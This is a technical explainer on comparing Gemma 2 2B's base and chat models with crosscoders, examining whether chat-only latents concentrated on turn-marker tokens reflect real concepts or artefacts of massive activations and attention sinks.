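# Massive activations and attention sinks at special tokens as a confound when comparing base and chat model features

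## Comparing a base model and its chat version with one dictionary

A base language model is a neural network trained only to predict the next piece of text. Further training on conversations, called chat tuning, turns it into a chat model that answers questions and follows instructions. Model diffing is the study of what this further training changes inside the network. One method is to train a single dictionary of features on the internal states of both models, then pick out the features that only the chat model appears to have.

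Researchers who applied this method to Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, found chat-only features for harmful requests, false statements by the user, and questions about the model's own feelings. Many of these features are active mainly on the tokens that mark turns in a conversation. Chat tuning may have made those tokens important, but the pattern could also arise because transformers like Gemma produce extremely large values (massive activations) at a few special tokens regardless of what the text means. Any test of these explanations depends on how the method assigns features to one model or the other, and the original version often assigned them wrongly.

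### Activations and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or special symbols, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, it has one vector per token, called the token's activation. The length of this vector is its norm. The activations discussed here come from the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output. According to *Gemma 2* (2024), the technical report by Google DeepMind's Gemma Team, the 2B model has 26 layers, and each activation has 2,304 entries.

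A concept usually corresponds to a direction in activation space that is spread over many entries, so reading the entries one at a time reveals little. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding such directions. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) describes the standard design. An encoder turns an activation into a long list of strengths, nearly all zero, with one strength for each latent, or dictionary element. A decoder multiplies each latent's direction by its strength and adds the results. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder until this sum is close to the original activation. A latent fires on a token when its strength there is above zero, and people guess its meaning from the texts on which it fires.

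### A Gemma conversation, token by token

Chat models receive conversations in a fixed format. Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions* lists four control tokens for it: one that opens a turn, one that closes a turn, and the words "user" and "model", which name the speaker. If a user writes "Hi" and the model replies "Hello", the network processes this sequence, with the template tokens in bold:

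BOS · **start_of_turn** · **user** · newline · Hi · **end_of_turn** · newline · **start_of_turn** · **model** · newline · Hello · **end_of_turn** · newline

BOS is the special token at the start of any text, whether or not the text is a conversation. The newlines are ordinary characters in fixed places. When the model is about to answer, its input ends just after the second role name and the newline that follows it, so several template tokens separate the end of the question from the first word of the reply. These names apply through Gemma 3; Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* introduces different turn markers.

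Every conversation in Gemma's chat tuning used the official chat template, which makes it awkward to compare the chat model fairly with the base model. In *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, Kissane and colleagues replaced the template with plain "User:" and "Assistant:" labels because they found that it often breaks the base model. They suspected that this might make them miss some chat features. They also avoided giving the template only to the chat model, which would have given the two models different preceding tokens.

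### The crosscoder

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder, a dictionary that reads and reconstructs several activations at once, in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). They used it to follow features across the layers of one model and to compare two models. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest study that uses crosscoders to compare a base model with its chat version, and the formulas below mostly follow its notation.

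Both models process the same text, and at each token the researcher records one activation from each, taken from the same layer: $h^{\text{base}}(x)$ and $h^{\text{chat}}(x)$, where $x$ is the text up to and including that token. The encoder combines the two into one strength per latent:

$$f_j(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(e_j^{\text{base}} \cdot h^{\text{base}}(x) + e_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot h^{\text{chat}}(x) + b_j\right)$$

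Here $e_j^{\text{base}}$ and $e_j^{\text{chat}}$ are the encoder's weights for latent $j$, $b_j$ is a constant, and ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. Two decoders then rebuild the two activations from the same strengths:

$$\tilde h^{\text{base}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde h^{\text{chat}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

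Both models share $f_j(x)$, so a latent that fires for one also fires for the other, and only its decoder directions can differ. If a concept helps reconstruct the chat activation but not the base activation, training should shrink the length of $d_j^{\text{base}}$ towards zero. The method relies on this shrinkage as its signal.

Without some limit on the number of active latents the dictionary would be useless for interpretation. Lindsey and colleagues imposed the limit with an L1 penalty, a charge that grows with the strength of each latent. For two models their loss is

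$$\|h^{\text{base}} - \tilde h^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|h^{\text{chat}} - \tilde h^{\text{chat}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j(x)\left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the price of activity. Without the decoder norms in the last term, training could dodge the charge by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions. Adding the two norms separately also has a side effect, which Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, point out: it encourages latents that belong to one model only. Suppose the chat decoder has norm 1 and the base decoder 0.1. Cutting the base decoder to zero lowers the sum from 1.1 to 1. Had the penalty treated the pair as one long vector, its norm would fall only from about 1.005 to 1, and there would be almost no pressure to cut.

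BatchTopK, which Bussmann and colleagues devised for SAEs, keeps the $n \times k$ largest latent activations in a batch of $n$ tokens and sets the rest to zero. The number of active latents therefore varies between tokens, and in their GPT-2 experiment the BOS token had very few. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so the result for one token no longer depends on the other tokens in the batch. Minder and colleagues applied BatchTopK to crosscoders, ranking latents by $f_j(x)(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|)$. The decoder norms affect the ranking, but the loss does not penalize them.

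### Sorting latents by decoder norm

To sort the latents, Minder and colleagues compute the relative norm difference:

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\left(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|\right)}\right)$$

The score is 0 when the chat decoder has zero length, 0.5 when the two norms are equal, and 1 when the base decoder has zero length. Latents that score 0.1 or below count as base-only, those from 0.4 to 0.6 as shared, and those at 0.9 or above as chat-only. The label "chat-only" slightly overstates the difference, because at a score of 0.9 the base decoder is still one fifth as long as the chat decoder. Other papers, including *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) and *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), a variant for narrow fine-tuning, divide one norm by the sum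 of both. A latent that scores 0.9 here would score about 0.83 on that scale, so the two scales need different cut-offs.

Activation size affects the score. Minder and colleagues observed larger norms in the chat model overall, which shifts the whole distribution of scores towards the chat model, including the scores of latents that both models use.

Lindsey and colleagues first plotted these relative norms for Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, using a crosscoder with one million features trained on the middle layer. The features fell into three clear groups, one shared by both models and one specific to each, with between four and five thousand features in each model-specific group. They could not easily interpret most of the model-specific features. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues later found, in smaller models of the same kind, that model-specific features fired about ten times as often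 as shared ones, frequently in unrelated contexts. They attributed this to the dictionary's limited number of features. A shared feature reduces the error in both models, so a model-specific feature has to fire in more contexts to reduce the total error as much.

### Two faults of the L1 penalty

A concept that exists only in the chat model should produce a base decoder of zero length. Inferring from a zero-length base decoder that a concept exists only in the chat model is less reliable, and Minder and colleagues identified two ways this inference can fail under the L1 penalty.

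The first is called Complete Shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes an amount $c$ to an activation and the latent reconstructs an amount $p$ of it. With squared error and a sparsity penalty of weight $\lambda$, the loss is $(c - p)^2 + \lambda p$, which is lowest at $p = c - \lambda/2$, or at zero if $c$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$. If $\lambda$ is 1 and the concept contributes 2 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, training leads the latent to reconstruct 1.5 in the chat model and 0 in the base model. The latent gets a perfect chat-only score although the concept is present in both models, and the missing 0.4 becomes part of the base model's reconstruction error.

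Latent Decoupling splits a concept that both models share into a base-only latent and a chat-only latent. Suppose both models represent the concept identically and it appears in both with strength $\alpha$. One shared latent can reconstruct it at an L1 penalty proportional to $\alpha(\|d^{\text{base}}\| + \|d^{\text{chat}}\|)$. A pair of latents, one with only a base decoder and one with only a chat decoder, can reconstruct exactly the same activations, with penalties proportional to $\alpha\|d^{\text{base}}\|$ and $\alpha\|d^{\text{chat}}\|$ that add up to the same total. The L1 loss is therefore the same whether the dictionary describes the concept correctly or includes a spurious chat-only latent.

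In their L1 crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only latent with nearly the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9). Some pairs fired together much of the time. About 60% fired mainly in different contexts, which suggests that the two models encode some concepts alike but use them on different occasions. That difference in use is a real effect of chat tuning, but it doesn't mean the chat model learned a new concept.

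BatchTopK should reduce both problems. It doesn't penalize decoder norms, so nothing pushes a small but useful base decoder to zero. It also limits the number of latent activations in each batch, which discourages decoupling because a decoupled pair uses two activations where a shared latent uses one.

### Latent Scaling

To check latents one by one, Minder and colleagues developed Latent Scaling. It takes a latent's chat direction $d$ and its strengths on many tokens, and asks by what factor $\beta$ one should multiply them to match some target vectors as closely as possible. With the strengths stacked in a vector $f$ and the targets in the rows of a matrix $Y$, this is an ordinary least-squares problem with a closed-form solution:

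$$\beta = \underset{\beta}{\mathrm{argmin}} \sum_i \|\beta f_i\, d - y_i\|^2 = \frac{d^{\top}(Y^{\top} f)}{\|f\|^2\, \|d\|^2}$$

If the latent is either on or off and the concept is either absent or present at size $\alpha$, then $\beta$ equals $\alpha$ times the probability that the concept is present when the latent is on. In general, $\beta$ is an average over tokens, weighted by the square of the latent's strength, so a few tokens with very high strengths can determine its value.

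The researchers compute $\beta$ four times, with two targets in each model. The first target is the reconstruction error, after removing the latent's own contribution from the reconstruction. If a concept was in the base activations and the penalty erased it, it will turn up there. The second is the reconstruction itself, which contains the concept if other latents have rebuilt it. Dividing the base value by the chat value gives two ratios:

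$$\nu^{\varepsilon} = \frac{\beta^{\varepsilon,\text{base}}}{\beta^{\varepsilon,\text{chat}}}, \qquad \nu^{r} = \frac{\beta^{r,\text{base}}}{\beta^{r,\text{chat}}}$$

A high error ratio $\nu^{\varepsilon}$ suggests Complete Shrinkage, and a high reconstruction ratio $\nu^{r}$ suggests Latent Decoupling. Both should be near 1 for shared latents. A chat-only latent counts as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The reconstruction limit is looser because latents overlap, so even a truly chat-specific direction will be partly present in the base reconstruction.

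If a latent passes the test, its direction is largely missing from the base model's activations where the latent fires, but the test does not show why. A direction that carries information about a refusal would pass, and so would an unusually large component that only the chat model produces at a turn marker. Minder and colleagues acknowledge the related limitation that a crosscoder cannot distinguish new latents from old ones that have begun to fire in new places.

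### The counts in Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Each crosscoder had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active on an average token. The training text consisted of 100 million tokens from web pages and 100 million from chat logs.

| Latents | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only (0 to 0.1) | 1,437 | 5 |
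| Shared (0.4 to 0.6) | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only (0.9 to 1) | 3,176 | 134 |
| Chat-only by false attribution | 2,132 (67.1%) | 1 (0.7%) |

The last row counts chat-only latents with a scaling ratio above 0.6. Some latents below that cutoff still fail the stricter test for chat-specific latents, so the other third of the L1 set is not all chat-specific. Most of the L1 chat-only latents fail the stricter test, while most of the BatchTopK ones pass it. L1 also did worse on Llama 3.1 8B, where 49.5% of its chat-only latents were false, compared with 13.4% for BatchTopK. Kissane and colleagues' crosscoder, trained with an L1 penalty and without the chat template, has 265 chat-only latents among 16,384. Minder and colleagues think the missing template and the smaller dictionary may partly explain the low number.

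Despite the drop from 3,176 to 134, BatchTopK finds more latents than L1 when judged by the scaling ratios, with 301 falling below a strict limit of 0.2, compared with 13 for L1. Within the BatchTopK crosscoder, the relative norm difference also correlates well with the two ratios (0.73 for reconstruction and 0.87 for error), so it is a reasonable guide there.

The 134 are still a selective sample. A latent that lowers the loss by 0.6 in each model reduces the total loss more than one that lowers it by 1.0 in the chat model alone, so with limited places the second may never enter the dictionary. When Minder and colleagues filled the places independently for each model, they got more chat-only latents, but also more decoupling and no increase in chat-specific latents. Jiralerspong and Bricken instead reserve part of the dictionary for each model. In their synthetic tests, this recovered more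 of the true one-model concepts but generally also produced more false ones. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) replaced the crosscoder with SAEs trained on the chat activations or on the difference between chat and base activations. Both kinds yielded many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder had.

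## How many chat-specific latents fire on template tokens

Minder and colleagues report that 40% of the 134 chat-only latents (about 54) in the BatchTopK crosscoder for layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B fire predominantly on template tokens. This percentage is for chat-only latents, most of which are also chat-specific.

"Predominantly" means that more than half of a latent's positive activations fall on template tokens. Each activation counts once, regardless of its strength, whereas Latent Scaling gives strong activations far more weight. If a latent fires weakly on many ordinary words and very strongly on one turn marker, the share of its activations on template tokens can be low even though the turn marker largely determines its scaling ratios.

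The pattern is stronger among chat-only latents with low Latent Scaling ratios. In both the L1 and the BatchTopK crosscoder, most of these latents fire predominantly on template tokens. Complete Shrinkage and Latent Decoupling are therefore unlikely to be the main cause. A stricter filter removes the latents that these faults create, so it should weaken the pattern if they had produced it. A mechanical cause is still possible, because a large but meaningless component at turn markers would also produce low ratios.

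### Shares of individual latents

Minder and colleagues list 15 interpretable latents from the BatchTopK crosscoder, with the share of each latent's activations that falls on template tokens:

| Latent | Fires on | Template share | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38009 | A refusal the model has just given | 96.6% | 0.06 |
| 4622 | Requests for detailed information | 93.3% | 0.08 |
| 50586 | Jokes | 68.3% | 0.28 |
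| 54087 | Requests to rewrite or paraphrase | 58.7% | 0.14 |
| 24613 | Harmful content in the user's message | 54.3% | 0.18 |
| 10925 | Requests for a summary | 49.7% | 0.20 |
| 7736 | Sensitive content in general | 48.0% | 0.15 |
| 62019 | False statements by the user | 47.5% | 0.22 |
| 69447 | The requested length of the reply | 39.8% | 0.26 |
| 6583 | Questions beyond the model's knowledge | 38.7% | 0.25 |
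| 20384 | Stereotypes about race or gender | 32.3% | 0.25 |
| 2138 | Questions about the model's own feelings | 27.5% | 0.43 |
| 70149 | Requests for harmful instructions | 27.0% | 0.22 |
| 58070 | Requests with missing information | 24.8% | 0.38 |
| 14350 | False statements by the user | 16.0% | 0.33 |

(The paper describes latents 24613 and 20384 differently in different places. The descriptions here follow its figures, which show example prompts.)

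Five of the 15 latents are above 50%, and three more are between 47% and 50%, so lowering the cut-off to 45% would raise the count from five to eight. Latent 62019, one of those three, falls just short of counting as predominantly active on template tokens, although the researchers describe it as similar to latent 14350 but more strongly active on those tokens.

Latents with low reconstruction ratios tend to have high template shares. The six with the lowest ratios all have shares of about 48% or more, while the three with the highest ratios have shares below 28%. Over all 15, the rank correlation between ratio and share is about −0.74. The five L1 latents that the researchers describe fit the same pattern. Four have shares between 72% and 93%. The fifth, for complex ethical questions, has a share of 20.2% and a reconstruction ratio of 0.59, which is too high for a chat-specific latent.

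A latent with a high template share can still have a specific meaning. The two latents with the highest shares fire after refusals and on requests for detail, which are not properties of the template. But both come from a list of interpretable latents. To interpret a latent, the researchers read texts on which it fired at various strengths, formed a hypothesis and tested it on prompts they wrote themselves. A latent that fired equally at every turn marker would probably not have made the list, so the list does not show how many of the 54 depend on content.

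An automated test covered far more latents. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B describe each latent from examples, then scored how well the description separated new texts on which the latent fires from texts of similar meaning on which it does not. Among the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norm difference, scores were about equal for latents with low and high scaling ratios. If the low-ratio latents were mostly meaningless activity at turn markers, one might expect them to be harder to describe. But the test is weak evidence on this point, because "fires on the newline before the reply" accurately describes a latent and could score well without naming any concept.

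### The base rate

How surprising these shares are depends on how much of the text consists of template tokens. One question and one reply in Gemma's format contain ten template tokens, of which six are turn and role tokens and four are newlines in fixed places. If the whole exchange were 200 tokens long, a latent that fired on tokens at random would have a template share of 10/200, or 5%.

With $s$ for a latent's template share and $b$ for the base rate, the latent is

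$$R = \frac{s/(1-s)}{b/(1-b)}$$

times as likely to fire on a given template token as on a given other token. At a base rate of 5%, a share of one half gives $R = 19$. Latent 38009, with its share of 96.6%, gives about 540, and latent 14350, with 16.0%, gives 3.6. In this example even the latent with the lowest share in the table prefers template tokens.

The base rate depends on the length of the exchange. In a 50-token exchange it is 20%, so a latent with a share of one half is four times as likely to fire on a template token as on any other token, and latent 14350 fires slightly less often on template tokens than elsewhere. Web pages, which made up half of the training text, lower the base rate because they contain no turn markers. In an equal mixture of web text and 200-token exchanges, a latent that fired at random would have a share of 2.5%. That baseline is too low for a latent that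 responds to users' requests, since such a latent would rarely fire on web pages.

Counting tokens also assumes that every token has the same number of active latents, which BatchTopK does not require. Suppose each template token in the 200-token exchange had 300 active latents and every other token had 100. Template tokens would then receive 3,000 of 22,000 activations, so even an average latent would have a template share of about 14%, well above the 5% expected from counting tokens. A better base rate would be the template share for shared latents on the same text, which would account for both conversation length and the number of active latents per token.

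Whether BOS counts as a template token can affect a latent's template share much more than the base rate. Minder and colleagues define template tokens as special tokens that separate user messages from model responses, and their glossary gives start_of_turn, user, model and end_of_turn as examples. BOS does not fit this definition well, but the glossary lists only examples, so it is unclear whether BOS is included. Including it would raise the base rate in the 200-token exchange only from 5% to 5.5%, but would raise the template share of a latent that fires only on BOS from 0% to 100%. Such a latent would provide no information about chat, because BOS also opens texts that are not conversations, and its activity could not depend on the conversation, because no text comes before BOS. A count of template latents should therefore report BOS separately.

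The crosscoder tends to learn model-specific latents that fire often, which may also raise the share. Turn markers appear in every conversation, so a chat-only direction at these markers reduces the error far more often than a direction for a rare kind of request. The 54 latents could therefore all be genuine and still be overrepresented among the differences between the models. Chat-specific latents from the SAEs that Dumas and colleagues trained in place of the crosscoder fire about as often as shared ones, so their template shares would be a useful check on the 40%.

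### Four explanations

A concentration of latents on template tokens can be misleading in two ways. It can be a measurement artefact, where the dictionary shows a difference that the activations do not contain or exaggerates a small one. It can also be a real difference between the two models' activations that the dictionary captures correctly but that carries no information about the conversation. Better training of the dictionary should remove an artefact but leave a real difference in place, so a latent that survives every correction to the dictionary may still not represent a concept.

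There are four explanations to consider, and more than one may be true, even of the same latent.

The chat model may use template tokens to hold information about the conversation, such as whether a request is harmful or how long the reply should be. Minder and colleagues favour this reading and conclude that template tokens play a crucial role in shaping chat behaviour. If this reading is right, how strongly a latent fires on the same template token should change with the conversation's content, and a few contrasting prompts in their paper support this.

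Gemma computes each activation from the current token and the tokens before it. In the ten-token example, the first start_of_turn, the word "user" and the newline after it come before the user's message, so only the other seven tokens can hold information about it. If latents fire on template tokens because those tokens store information about the message, they should be active on the later template tokens and either silent or constant on the first three. A single template share for each latent hides this difference because it combines both groups.

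Chat tuning may have changed the size of the activations at template tokens, or turned some of these tokens into attention sinks, which receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. The crosscoder would then need latents to reconstruct this change, and the latents would pass Latent Scaling because the base model lacks it, even if they represented no concept. If this explanation is right, the latents should fire with nearly the same strength whatever the user writes, including on template tokens that come before the message. The difference should also appear when researchers compare the two models' activations directly, without a dictionary. Finding that replacing activations at template tokens affects the model's output would not refute this explanation, because a changed sink can also affect the output.

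Dumas and colleagues have some indirect evidence that part of the difference between the models is irrelevant to behaviour. Their SAE trained on activation differences reconstructed 82% of the variance, compared with 91% for the SAE trained on chat activations, yet it reproduced the chat model's behaviour much better. They take this as a hint that the difference SAE leaves out some noise that doesn't affect behaviour. The percentages are not directly comparable because the two SAEs reconstruct different vectors, and the result does not show that the noise is at template tokens.

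A constant difference can still be meaningful. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares models' activations before and after further training on a narrow subject, using the first few tokens of random, unrelated text. The difference still revealed the subject, and adding it to the model's activations made the model produce text resembling its training data. Chat tuning is much broader, so the result may not carry over, but it shows that a difference at fixed positions can contain information about the training even when it contains none about the text being processed. Constant strength across prompts is therefore evidence against stored information about the conversation, but not against information about the training.

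**Distorted dictionary training.** If activations at template tokens are unusually long, errors on those tokens count more in the training loss. With squared error, a token whose activation is ten times as long contributes 100 times as much to the loss for the same relative error. The dictionary may then use many latents for a few template tokens and split a single difference into several latents. Under this explanation, the 40% is a measurement artefact, and the share should fall when researchers scale all activations to a similar length or leave the longest ones out of training, even though the two models stay the same. The agreement between the L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders is not evidence against this explanation, because both learned from the same activations and would be exposed to the same distortion.

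The base model may have rarely or never seen the turn markers in training, since they belong to a format that Google uses for chat tuning. Its activations at these tokens could then be poorly organized, and almost anything the chat model does there would look new. The difference between the models would be real, but it would reflect the base model's lack of training on the markers as much as anything chat tuning added. It should be largest at start_of_turn and end_of_turn, and smaller at "user", "model" and the newlines, which are common in ordinary text. It should also shrink if ordinary words replace the markers.

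In their Llama experiments, Minder and colleagues replaced three template tokens with a double newline or a row of hash signs because some template tokens have very different embeddings (the vectors with which tokens enter the network) in the base and chat models. Gemma did not have this problem. The BatchTopK crosscoders still found 97 chat-only latents in Llama 3.1 8B and 17 in Llama 3.2 1B, so chat-only latents can appear without the unfamiliar tokens. The counts do not show how many of these latents fire on the substitutes. Gemma's base model may still not have learned to use the template tokens, since two models can share an embedding that only one of them has learned to use.

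The paper also compares two pairs of models in which both models had already gone through chat or reasoning training. One pair is the Gemma chat model and a version tuned on medical text, and the other is a small reasoning model and a version given more reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. In both cases, the BatchTopK crosscoder found no latents that scored 0.9 or above for the further-trained model. The base model's unfamiliarity with template tokens as a source of chat-specific latents would explain this, because both models in each pair were already familiar with conversations. But both kinds of further training were also narrower than chat tuning and may have changed the models less. A more direct test would be to train a base model on the turn markers without training it how to answer.

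## High norms, massive activations, attention sinks and delimiter outliers

If template tokens attract latents for mechanical reasons, the cause should show up in the size of their activations or in the attention they receive. Four terms describe such irregularities. A token has a high norm when its activation vector is large as a whole, and a massive activation when individual entries in that vector are extremely large. An attention sink is a token that receives a disproportionate share of attention, and a delimiter outlier is an unusual activation at a delimiter token. The first three often occur together at the first token of a text, but they may not at a turn marker, so measuring one of them there gives little evidence about the others.

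### Definitions

A token has a high norm if its activation is many times as long as the typical activation at the same layer. The researcher chooses the cut-off, for example ten times the median norm.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) first described massive activations systematically in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They use "activation" to mean a single entry in one token's vector, and call an entry massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude of all entries at that layer. The threshold of 100 is too high for small models, so McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) track the largest entry instead in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*. Massive activations are distinct from outlier features, which are coordinates with fairly large values at many tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B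 and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which was a coordinate with massive activations.

A vector with a massive activation almost always has a high norm, but a norm can also be high because many entries are moderately large. A vector with 2,304 entries, as in Gemma 2 2B, has a norm of 48 if each entry is 1. Raising one entry to 1,000 increases the norm to about 1,001. Raising every entry to 21 instead increases it to 1,008, and no entry stands out. Real models differ in how much of the norm comes from one entry. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports a maximum norm of 726.7 and a maximum entry of 643.0 in Pythia-410M, which suggests that one entry supplies most of the norm. In a 51-million-parameter model that McClendon and colleagues trained, removing the largest entry changed the overall size of the token's activation by only about 5%, because many other entries were also large.

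Attention sinks are a matter of how tokens read from each other. A layer contains several attention heads, and in each head every token divides a total weight of 1 among itself and the tokens before it. Let $\alpha_{tk}$ be the weight that token $t$ gives to token $k$. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, average this weight over a text of $T$ tokens:

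$$\text{sink-score}_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \alpha_{tk}$$

Token $k$ is a sink in that head if its score is at least 0.3, and a layer's sink rate is the share of its heads where token $k$ is a sink.

This score works for the first token but not for turn markers. Tokens cannot attend to later tokens, so token $k$ receives no attention from the $k$ tokens before it, and its score cannot exceed $(T-k)/T$. In a 200-token exchange, a turn marker at position 150 can score at most 0.25, even if every later token attends only to it. For late tokens, it is better to divide by $T-k$, the number of tokens that can attend to them.

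Delimiters are tokens that separate stretches of text, such as periods, commas and newlines. A delimiter outlier is a delimiter that has a high norm or a massive activation even though it is not the first token in the text. Most delimiters are not outliers. Turn markers also function as delimiters, but they are not necessarily outliers.

### Sizes and locations in different models

Sun, Chen and colleagues examined open models from several families, using short sentences and 100 texts of 4,096 tokens each. In each model, the massive activations occurred in the same few coordinates whatever the text:

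| Model | Largest value | Median | Coordinates | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 | 0.2 | 1415, 2533 | Starting token; first period or newline |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 | 0.4 | 2100, 4743 | Starting token only |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 | 0.3 | 2070, 3398 | Starting token; delimiters; words such as "and" and "of" |

GPT-2 and MPT resemble LLaMA2-13B, while LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Falcon-40B and Phi-2 resemble Mixtral. Massive activations are rare in all of them. For a short sentence in LLaMA2-7B, at most four of about 40,000 activations are massive.

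The coordinates have no special meaning. McClendon and colleagues compared three training runs of Pythia-410M with different random seeds and found that they had none of their three largest coordinates in common. Within one run, the coordinates settled early in training and were the same for ten unrelated texts. A chat model is trained from its base model, so its massive activations should normally stay in the same coordinates, although their size or the tokens where they occur could change.

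The values also barely depend on the text. In LLaMA2-13B, the largest averages 1,277.5 in magnitude, with a standard deviation of 14.6 over 100 texts. Sun, Chen and colleagues overwrote the massive activations at the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 4.88 to 5,729 on Wikipedia text, but setting them to their average values left it at 4.88. The model's predictions therefore depend on these activations, but not on any information they hold about the text. A massive activation of this kind at a turn marker could not store a user's request, though the other entries in the same vector could.

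Some models depend less on massive activations. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on more models, this time with a BOS token at the start. Zeroing the massive activations raised perplexity from 8.05 to 101.73 in Gemma 2 2B, but only from 6.38 to 7.09 in Gemma 2 9B. In both models, the massive activations appeared only when BOS was present. They found no massive activations in OLMo-2-7B.

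Sun, Chen and colleagues left BOS out of their main experiments, so the starting token in their results is usually an ordinary word. *House of Cards* (2024) shows that when BOS is added at the start of the text in Llama-2-7B, BOS has the massive activations and the first word loses them, while the first period keeps its own. If BOS comes after the first period, it has none. Whether a token is an outlier can therefore depend on its position, which is a reason to measure each template token in every position where it occurs.

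### How a massive activation arises

Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced massive activations in Llama and Qwen models to one or two early blocks. In Llama 2 7B, the source is the feed-forward block of layer 2. For the tokens concerned, coordinate $k$ of this block's output is approximately

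$$F_k(\tilde h) \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot \tilde h)^2$$

where $\tilde h$ is the normalized input, $s$ is a direction fixed by the block's weights, and $\lambda_k$ is extremely large for a few coordinates. The output grows with the square of the alignment, so doubling $s \cdot \tilde h$ quadruples it. The few coordinates have nearly the same $s$, which explains why they become large together and in nearly fixed proportions. Most tokens are almost perpendicular to $s$ and gain very little.

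The massive activations then stay nearly constant in the residual stream, because the amounts that later blocks add to these coordinates are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller. A block near the end finally adds roughly the opposite amount, which cancels most of the activation. In Llama 2 7B, this happens in layer 31 of 32.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar process in Qwen3-4B. At one early layer, the normalization before the feed-forward block enlarges the first token's activation more than those of other tokens, and the feed-forward block amplifies it much further. After that layer, the first token's activation points in almost the same direction for every input. In Pythia-410M and Qwen2-7B, however, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that massive activations develop in more than one stage. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also trained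 a model with attention blocks in place of feed-forward blocks, and massive activations still appeared, though they were smaller and built up gradually.

The first token reaches the direction $s$ so reliably because it can attend only to itself. Early attention blocks therefore apply the same fixed linear map to it in every text, and training can steer the result towards $s$. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 vocabulary items develop massive activations when they come first, but they rarely do so elsewhere. Delimiters can reach $s$ the same way if they attend mostly to themselves in early heads. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) supports this account with an intervention. Forcing a token in the middle of a text to attend only to itself made it a stronger sink in all five models and at all three positions tried. If turn markers become outliers in this way, they should attend mostly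 to themselves in the early layers, which researchers can check directly.

### How normalization produces a sink

Before each attention block, most current models rescale every token's activation to a standard size. The usual operation is RMSNorm, which, apart from a learned scale for each coordinate, is

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\|h\|}$$

with $d$ the number of entries. Suppose a token in a model with $d = 2{,}304$ has two massive entries, 1,000 and 600, and all its other entries have size 1. Its norm is about 1,167. Normalization turns the two massive entries into about 41 and 25 and shrinks every other entry to 0.04. A second token with the same two massive entries but unrelated values elsewhere would come out almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.998. The information in the ordinary entries is still in the residual stream, but very little of it reaches the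 attention block.

An attention head computes a query from the current token and a key from each token it can attend to, and the attention weight grows with their dot product. If a token's input to the head is nearly constant across texts, its key is too. When the head's queries usually point towards that key, the token receives a large weight in every text, regardless of content.

The head then adds up the tokens' value vectors in proportion to the weights. When the sink's value vector is short, a head that attends mostly to the sink outputs almost nothing. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) describes a head in Gemma 7B that reacts when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to BOS, with little effect on the output. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the sink tokens contribute nearly the same vector to every later token, like a constant added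 to the head's output.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested the causal chain in LLaMA3-8B by removing what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to BOS. The norm of BOS then stayed at no more than twice that of the other tokens, and the sink rate, which had been between 0.85 and 1, fell to zero. In this trained model, the sinks depend on the massive activations.

### Sinks without massive activations, and the reverse

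Models trained in a different way can have one without the other. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7B models from scratch in the style of Llama and changed one part of the design at a time. Their sink ratio measures how common first-token sinks are across heads:

| Training variant | Sink ratio | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with normalization before each block | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Normalization after each block as well | 44.7% | 520 |
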